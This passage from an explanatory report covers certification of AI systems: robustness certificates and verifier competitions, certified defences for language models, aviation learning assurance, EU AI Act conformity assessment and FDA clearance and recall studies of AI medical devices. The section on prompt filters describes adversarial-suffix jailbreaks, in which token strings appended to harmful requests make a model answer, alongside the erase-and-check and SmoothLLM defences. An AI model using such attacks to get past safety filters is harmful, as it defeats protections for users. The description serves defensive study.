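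Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so testers use a confidence bound from the sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same class, the 95% lower bound on pA is 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.4 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 2.0. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being based on an overestimate of pA, unless the tester chooses a stricter confidence level. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of copies as tens or hundreds of thousands per input. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so an operator who runs the network once on the original image does not get the guarantee.

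### Certified accuracy and the 2026 competition

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet figures below come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The rest come from the LipNeXt and smoothing papers.

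| Method | Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 for each value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Certified training | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 for each value | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
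| Randomised smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | length 1 | 57% | 37% |

A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. At this length, smoothing certified far more of ImageNet in 2019 than LipNeXt does now. But LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of runs per image.

The annual competition compares verifiers, programs that try to prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, but the entrants vote on which problems go into this track. On a harder task, the same verifier tried to certify 10,000 images for each of six networks produced by certified training, and left 5% of the cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

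The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The two vision transformers, whose design is closest to that of language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each because the team that proposed them made them small enough to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, had none. But a lack of known errors is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and then reports that a property holds, a method its own developer describes as unsound. The competition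 credited it with 204 such verdicts and counted only two incorrect results.

As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq did for Claude's library proofs. Rounding would still be a problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Computers round at every step, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

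### What carries over to language models

Researchers have so far certified only parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. To cover a whole model, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes verifying one block at a time and checking that each block's output range fits inside the input range verified for the next. The verified ranges are still too small to pass this check. At one layer of GPT-2, the range would have to be about five times as large.

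These methods are also poorly suited to text, because a word can't change by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. A network converts words into lists of numbers, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a limit on changes to those numbers does not correspond to a limit on changes to the text. It adds that such limits loosen from layer to layer and prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require. Checking every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens.

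One benchmark in the competition uses networks that classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The researchers rephrased each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn the versions into points, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then has to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same class. The proof covers only that box, and a new user's wording may fall outside it.

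### Filters that recheck a shortened prompt

A more practical certificate for language models works directly on the text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defend against attacks that add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request so that a model answers it. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

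If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure must reject the attacked version, whatever the added tokens are. Its certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. The filter's accuracy was 92% when Llama 2 was the filter, and 100% for a small classifier the team trained on prompts from the same collection.

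The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. The table gives approximate numbers for a 100-token prompt, counting the added tokens.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 300 | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | 167,000 | more than 10^20 |

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the trained classifier.

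The guarantee of erase-and-check is exact, but it covers only harmful requests that the filter catches in their plain form. It also doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, or adds even one token more than the limit.

Other prompt defences adapt randomised smoothing. SmoothLLM alters random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change, which rarely holds in practice. The paper found that attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and it proposes a probabilistic certificate based on measurements of two known attacks. An attack that survives more edits would fall outside those measurements.

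### Whether small changes are the right specification

Most harms people fear from AI don't come from tiny changes to numbers. A chatbot can give dangerous advice in reply to an ordinary question, and a certificate that the advice stays the same under small changes would not make it any safer. Attackers on language models don't need to keep their changes small either, because the changes don't have to go unnoticed. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends statistical guarantees about the whole system instead, since analysing a component alone can miss dangers that arise when it interacts with the rest.

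Some systems do receive a few measurements with known limits of error, and small numerical changes in those measurements are a real hazard. An aircraft landing on instruments, for example, needs a controller that does not change its decision because the altimeter is slightly off.

Collision avoidance is the best case for certification. The competition's ACAS Xu networks use five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft to advise whether and which way to turn. Each network has only 300 neurons, so verifiers can prove properties over whole regions of flight conditions, not just around single points. Some of the original proofs took days, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Another set of problems, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. It lets 2 to 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%,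 far more than the changes in image certificates.

Robustness is harder to certify when a network relies on a camera. One benchmark on indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a network uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The verifier cannot check every possible view of a taxiway, so a second network generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof then covers the generated images, which may differ from what a real camera would capture.

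The criticism therefore applies to chatbots but mostly not to systems with a few well-understood sensors. Even for those systems, a proof about the network does not show that the aircraft is safe to fly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, concludes that AI has great potential in collision avoidance and flight control but that how to certify it remains uncertain. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on monitoring systems while they run.

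## Certifying how a system was developed: aviation, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

A robustness certificate describes a finished network, whereas aircraft regulators have long relied on evidence about how a system was developed. They check how engineers specified, built and tested it, and infer from this that the system is sound. They need such evidence because, as Littlewood and Strigini showed, no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

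### The chain from requirement to code

US and European regulators accept the same standard for aircraft software, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. It requires more work for software whose failure could do more harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter on its own |
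| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

Suppose one requirement is that an alarm sounds if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers split this into detailed requirements, write code for each, and record which lines belong to which requirement. They write the tests from the requirements and then check which lines the tests ran. If a line never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. The team can then find functions nobody asked for that ordinary testing would probably miss, such as leftover code that silences the alarm.

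This chain breaks when a system learns its behaviour from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that nobody can link a network's individual weights to requirements. Measuring which parts of the network the tests exercised is also uninformative, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, even on a network that mistakes a motorway for a runway.

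### Four levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published two main documents, neither of them binding, on what should replace the chain. NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025) proposes EASA's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper (3 June 2026) explores techniques and uses beyond that proposal.

Both classify systems by how much authority people hand over to them. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The right-hand column below illustrates the levels with a camera system that recognises runways.

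| Level | Division of work | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts landing footage overnight |
| 1 | The AI assists a person, who makes the decisions | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | The AI decides or acts under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands an aircraft with no pilot on board |

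A system's level of authority does not determine how dangerous its failure could be. A Level 1 display that outlines a taxiway could mislead a pilot in haze, so engineers also assess what a failure could cause and assign the system one of the letters from the previous table.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out much of Level 2. The association also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, this demand would achieve little, because a neural network can satisfy the existing coverage rule with one test.

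### Learning assurance

To compensate for the lost traceability, EASA starts with a declared operating domain, a precise description of the conditions the system must handle. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output arose in conditions for which they have evidence, even though they can't show which rule produced it.

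They gather that evidence through learning assurance. EASA defines this as all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that a developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process (quoted in Bezzecchi et al.). The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs it did not see in training, and be robust to disturbances.

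One use case in EASA's Concept Paper of March 2024 is a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean. The steps below use a simpler, invented example, a system that outlines the runway on the pilot's display.

1. Engineers describe the function. The pilot flies and decides, so it is Level 1. They judge that a wrong outline could have major effects, so it needs assurance level C.
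2. They declare the domain: paved runways, in daylight, from 500 metres to 5 kilometres away, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres.
3. They collect and label images from the whole domain, and set aside some airports for testing.
4. They train the model on the ground, record the data and settings that produced it, and freeze it.
5. They test the frozen model on the reserved airports, including images with glare, rain on the lens and roads that look like runways.
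6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's small computer and show that it still performs as well.
7. They design warnings for conditions outside the domain and train crews in the system's limits.
8. After approval, the operator records failures and watches for a decline in performance.

Engineers draw the process as a W made of two Vs. The first V covers the model's data, training and testing, and the second covers installing the model in the aircraft and testing the result.

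The third step is difficult. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes to check how much data each one holds. If the team divides four conditions, such as distance and the height of the sun, into ten ranges each, it gets 10,000 boxes. By the 3/n rule, the system must process about 300 images per box without an error to bound the failure rate in each box at 1%, which means 3 million images in total. With eight conditions, the total would be 30 billion. The boxes also cover only the conditions the team thought to list, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain.

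For the fifth step, EASA asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. The easiest to calculate comes from new images. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent images by at most

√(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

About 15,000 images reduce this margin to one percentage point. A bound calculated from the training images must allow for every network that training might have produced. A small network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^3,200,000 possible settings. The simplest such bound replaces ln 20 with ln(20 × 2^3,200,000), or about 2.2 million, so the same margin requires 11 billion images. Sharper bounds exist, but reserved test images are usually more practical evidence.

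However, 15,000 frames from ten landings are not independent, and the bound holds only for airports like the ones the team reserved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large domain completely. Bezzecchi and colleagues list methods being studied to fill the gap, including monitors that run during flight and formal analysis of networks.

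### Pilots, explanations and monitoring in use

EASA warns that a person placed "in the loop" also needs training, alerts and a realistic chance to take over. A pilot who first sees the real runway at 200 feet has only seconds to notice that the outline is wrong.

The crew therefore needs explanations relevant to the current situation, such as a warning that the system's output is uncertain. Engineers and accident investigators need more technical explanations, and may use heatmaps that mark which parts of an image influenced the output. Where nobody can explain a model fully, EASA expects extra safety measures.

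Monitoring has to continue after approval because runways, cameras and weather change. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) gives an example from machinery. If a system that detects people misses someone in five frames in a row, engineers treat this as a sign that their safety argument has failed and look for the cause. A runway system could use a similar rule if another onboard source, such as satellite positioning, confirms that a runway is in view.

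### What EASA's proposals exclude

NPA 2025-07 covers AI systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). EASA told Halldale that the proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be at first and bars certified systems from learning during operation. This keeps the approved model identical to the one engineers tested. Developers have to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled change process. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will not initially accept learned components at assurance levels A or B.

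Proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA (2026) presents it as exploration for future rules. For aircraft without a person in charge, it describes delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. If that monitoring system also learns from data, its developers face the same problem of evidence.

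Issue 03 also includes the idea of credit for a net safety benefit: a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable because refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths. But developers would have to prove the benefit before they received the credit, and if regulators accepted weak evidence of it, they could then require less evidence for the rest of the system's assurance.

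These rules are still some way from taking effect. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Until then, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

### The unfinished industry standard

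Manufacturers also need a detailed standard to work from, as they have for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing one, called ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 ballot comments still to resolve. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning expected in June 2027.

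The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in use, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the deployed model. It wants applicants to measure the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The FAA has also started with individual projects instead of general rules. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

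The Collins network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can check its answers against the algorithm's on as many cases as they like. Runway recognition has no such reference, and people have to label every image, so success with the Collins altitude adviser is weak evidence about camera systems. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported in October 2025 that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. At the time, the FAA and EASA were jointly assessing a Daedalean system that spots other aircraft.

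### Approval of automated vehicles

In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone sells it. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in afterwards, as it did with Waymo's recalls.

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It originally allowed this only up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Before approval, assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management and hazard analysis, then test the car on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also report safety-critical events afterwards.

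Unlike EASA's runway case, the regulation has a benchmark for behaviour, based on a competent human driver with a stated reaction time and braking force. If another car cuts in and that driver could have avoided a collision, the automated car should avoid it too. Assessors can test this directly, but only in the situations they stage. A broader UN regulation, drafted for adoption in 2026, extends the same mix of audits, tests and reporting to automated driving in general and adds a safety case.

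### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves the approval of aircraft and road vehicles to existing laws, which must take its requirements into account. EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response. For most other high-risk systems, the Act itself requires a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an independent body shows that the product meets the legal requirements. The maker must document its risk management, data governance, human oversight and testing, among other things.

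Under the EU AI Act, who checks a system depends on how it will be used. An outside assessor is called a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority has authorised.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
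| Safety components of products that already need an outside check | A notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes the amendment that postponed these dates. A main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the EU's request, were not ready. If a maker follows these technical standards, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The presumption reduces disputes over what the law means in practice, but its value depends on the standard, and requiring a documented test plan does not make the test hard to pass.

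Self-assessment is weaker evidence than assessment by an outsider. A company that overlooked a risk when it built a system will probably overlook it again when it assesses the system. Legal penalties give the company a reason to be careful, and investigators can examine its documentation after an accident, but the system can go on sale without any outsider having examined it.

According to Locherer and colleagues, the Act lets notified bodies inspect the data, demand further evidence or tests, gain access to the model and require retraining if it falls short. They also find that notified bodies have an accepted, systematic method for assessing conventional software but not for AI safety components. An assessor with the right to test a model therefore still has to decide which tests would show that it is safe. Locherer and colleagues also cite warnings that there may be too few notified bodies.

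### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want to show they manage AI responsibly can also get a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has a policy on AI, assigns responsibility for it, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own performance and corrects what goes wrong. The auditor samples records, interviews staff and returns for regular checks.

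The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor does not have to test any model's outputs. A company could hold the certificate while its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, if it had assessed that risk by its own procedure and decided what to do about it. Suppose 90% of companies with safe models could earn the certificate, and 75% of companies with unsafe ones. The certificate's likelihood ratio for the claim that a model is safe would then be 1.2. The ratio would be higher for the claim that somebody at the company is responsible for handling complaints about the model.

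### Does a good process produce a good model?

An audit of the development process can find errors that a test of the finished model would miss. If pictures of the same runway appear in both the training and test images, the model will score well, and only someone who checks how the team divided the data will see why. If the labellers made the same mistake in every image, the test will count the model as right whenever it repeats that mistake. An inspector who compares records may also discover that the aircraft carries a different version of the model from the one the team tested.

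Supporters can also point out that airliners have flown for decades on software that regulators approved in this way, and that coding errors have seldom caused a crash. But airliners also have backup computers, trained crews and investigators who study every accident. Without a comparison fleet whose software was developed less carefully, we cannot tell from the record how much of the safety comes from the development process.

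In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its requirements prescribed, but those requirements let a single faulty sensor activate it, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Engineers cannot detect a dangerous requirement by tracing code to it, because the code may implement that requirement correctly.

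The link between process and behaviour is even weaker for learned systems. A requirement specifies what code must do, whereas good data only makes good behaviour more likely. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that image classifiers trained identically except for their random starting weights can score about the same on an ordinary test but differently on blurred or otherwise altered pictures. The development records for two such models would be almost identical. Nobody has measured how often a team that meets every learning-assurance objective still produces a bad model, so the likelihood ratio for meeting those objectives is unknown.

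Process evidence is most convincing when it supports a measurement. Inspectors can use the data split, the declared domain and the version records to check the assumptions behind a statistical bound. These checks give more reason to trust a measured error rate than the developer's word alone, but they don't justify claiming a lower rate than the tests support. Regulators accept a good process as grounds for confidence far beyond what testing can show for conventional software at levels A and B, but not yet for learned systems, which is why EASA and the draft standard stop at level C.

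## Clearing a product for sale: medical devices and their recall record

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions and a database of recalls, so anyone can check whether devices with stronger evidence had fewer problems later.

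### Three routes to the American market

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the old one |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective in its own right, with clinical evidence |

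A 510(k) application compares a new device with an existing one, called the predicate. Under the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the two are equivalent only if they have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA relies partly on its earlier finding about the predicate, and asks for more evidence as the differences grow.

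That evidence often includes no tests on patients. FDA's draft *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that laboratory tests are enough in many cases, and that demanding clinical data then would conflict with a law limiting the agency to the "least burdensome" requirements. When the agency does need clinical data, a maker can sometimes supply medical records or published studies of a comparable device instead of a new trial. For image-reading software, the usual evidence is accuracy on stored scans.

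Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 devices from 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through 510(k) and nine through De Novo, and none went through premarket approval. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 for a De Novo request.

### How a chain of equivalent devices carries a gap forward

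A device cleared by comparison can become the predicate for the next one. Suppose the first product in a chain detects 90% of fractures, and each later maker's test is only large enough to rule out a fall of more than three percentage points from its predicate. The fourth successor could detect only 78%, even though every product in the chain passed its comparison. A reviewer who looked at absolute accuracy would notice this decline. But if nobody tested whether the first product helped patients, even four perfect comparisons would not show whether any of the products did.

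Such chains grow quickly. The 2024 devices in Almarie and colleagues' study cited 141 different predicates, of which 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and 50 of the 141 did not use AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found a similar share of non-AI predicates for devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. It also found that the AI's task often changed along the chain in radiology. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three intensive-care products whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or kinds of image.

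A recalled device can still serve as a predicate. The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it mislabelled or adulterated, but makers carry out most recalls voluntarily. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate. Some of those predicates may have had their faults corrected before they were used to clear a new device.

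*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, by the lawyer Shapiro, defends equivalence as the right approach for most medical devices. The argument works well for a thermometer, since people have decades of experience with older models, but less well for AI software, since people have little experience with a predicate that is only two years old.

### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. AI developers may want to retrain their models several times a year, so the FDA now lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan should contain a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release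 those changes without applying again.

For example, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to detect at least 90% of fractures in a set of images reserved for testing, and to raise false alarms for no more than 10% of healthy patients. Only versions that met both requirements could go out to hospitals.

The FDA advises makers to list only a limited number of changes in a plan, as Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*. New patient populations and fixes for safety problems are among the changes that do not belong in one, according to a summary of draft guidance for all devices by the consultancy The FDA Group.

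With a plan, the maker commits to a pass mark before seeing the result. The plan should also limit retries or require fresh images, so that an update can't pass by luck after many attempts. The evidence for an update has the same limits as the original evidence. If the FDA cleared the first version on its accuracy with stored scans, passing the same kind of test again does not show that the new version helps patients. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had a plan.

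### Two studies of recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate an earlier study reported for all 510(k) devices.

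Early recalls look common in any group of new devices, because many have not been on sale long enough to have late ones. The team's survival curve corrects for this and still shows first recalls concentrated at the start. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, a further 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The comparison with all 510(k) devices is less certain, because those devices dated from 2008 to 2017 and may have had longer follow-up.

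Lee and colleagues also recorded the validation reported in each device's FDA summary. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recall events, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

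*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The team estimated hazard ratios, which compare the recall rate at any given time between devices with and without a particular feature. Each ratio has a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

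| Feature | Recalled devices with the feature | Recalled devices in the comparison group | Hazard ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on clinical studies missing | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 13 of 505 with a study (2.6%) | 1.39 (0.84–3.52) |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 12 of 31 (38.7%) | 31 of 872 (3.6%) | 3.33 (0.97–10.71) |
| Software combined with a physical device | 29 of 239 (12.1%) | 14 of 664 (2.1%) | 4.45 (1.92–10.66) |

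Ren and colleagues conclude that devices with missing information had a higher risk of recall, but the evidence is weak once the model accounts for other features. They counted a feature as linked to recalls if its ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, so a feature could qualify despite a 20% chance that it had no effect or lowered the risk. The intervals in the first two rows include 1. For a typical radiology product with no reported problems, the model predicts a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. The intervals around these figures overlap almost entirely.

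The team found a clinical study for 492 of the 860 devices without a recall (57%) and for 13 of the 43 with one (30%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so a reported study raises the probability that a device has no recall from 95.2% to 97.4%. Other differences between the devices may explain part of this small increase.

### What a recall does and does not measure

A recall is a rough proxy for harm. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the legal definition, which covers correcting a product as well as removing it. A software patch can therefore count as a recall even if the fault hurt nobody.

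Conversely, a model can perform badly for years without being recalled. The Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals used, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside study while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. It reached hospitals without FDA clearance, so its record is not evidence about the 510(k) route, but a cleared product could fail unnoticed in the same way, because doctors may not learn of a missed case until much later, if at all.

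It is also unclear how many recalls concern the AI itself. Muehlematter and colleagues thought only a few might. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of their 182 events as diagnostic or measurement errors, but a mislabelled image or a mistake in ordinary code can also cause such errors. In Chen and colleagues' data, makers blamed software design for 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% for all 510(k) devices, but that category also covers ordinary code. The high rate for software combined with a physical device suggests that some faults were in the hardware.

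The number of recalls also depends on how many people use a product and how closely its maker checks it for faults. A device that no hospital bought will probably never be recalled. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push public companies to launch too early. Those companies may also sell more devices and have larger departments looking for faults, and the study did not adjust for sales.

The result for usage problems has another weakness. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem, but did not separate reports made before a recall from those that accompanied it. Some of the reports were manufacturers' notices about corrective action, which may describe the same event as the recall. If so, a strong association would be unsurprising and would not help predict the next recall.

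Finally, both studies relied on public documents to find out what clinical evidence existed, so they may have missed data that makers gave the FDA but the public summaries left out. Companies that report more fully could also be more careful in general, in which case requiring every company to run a study would reduce recalls less than the figures suggest.

### How three devices out of 1,357 became the count

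In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that the devices help patients. They accepted outcomes such as death, serious illness and quality of life as evidence, but not diagnostic accuracy. Of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 5, 2025, they linked 34 to registered trials, 12 to published papers and three to trials whose main measure was a patient outcome.

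The title is stronger than this method can support. The team found trials by following links from the FDA's summary pages to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and by automatically searching the medical literature for device names and outcome terms. A trial that began after clearance might have no link from the FDA's page. The literature search could miss a study published under a different product name, and a trial that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome would not qualify. The team acknowledges that some summary pages were inaccessible and that it did not look systematically for unregistered studies.

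Abulibdeh and colleagues' list seems to be missing at least one large trial, the Swedish mammography trial described below. That trial is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the FDA has authorised the software used in it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early result of the trial in their introduction, but they list no single-country trial from outside the US. Including it would have raised the count to four only if a cancer missed at screening counts as a patient outcome.

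Three is therefore a minimum, but even ten times that number would be only 2% of the devices. The low figure is less alarming for some products than for others. Software that sharpens a scan may need only a good test of image quality, but software that decides which patients a specialist sees first should have evidence about what happens to those patients.

### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

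The recall studies compare devices whose makers chose whether to run a clinical study, so the groups may differ in other ways. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the AI at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022.

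In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

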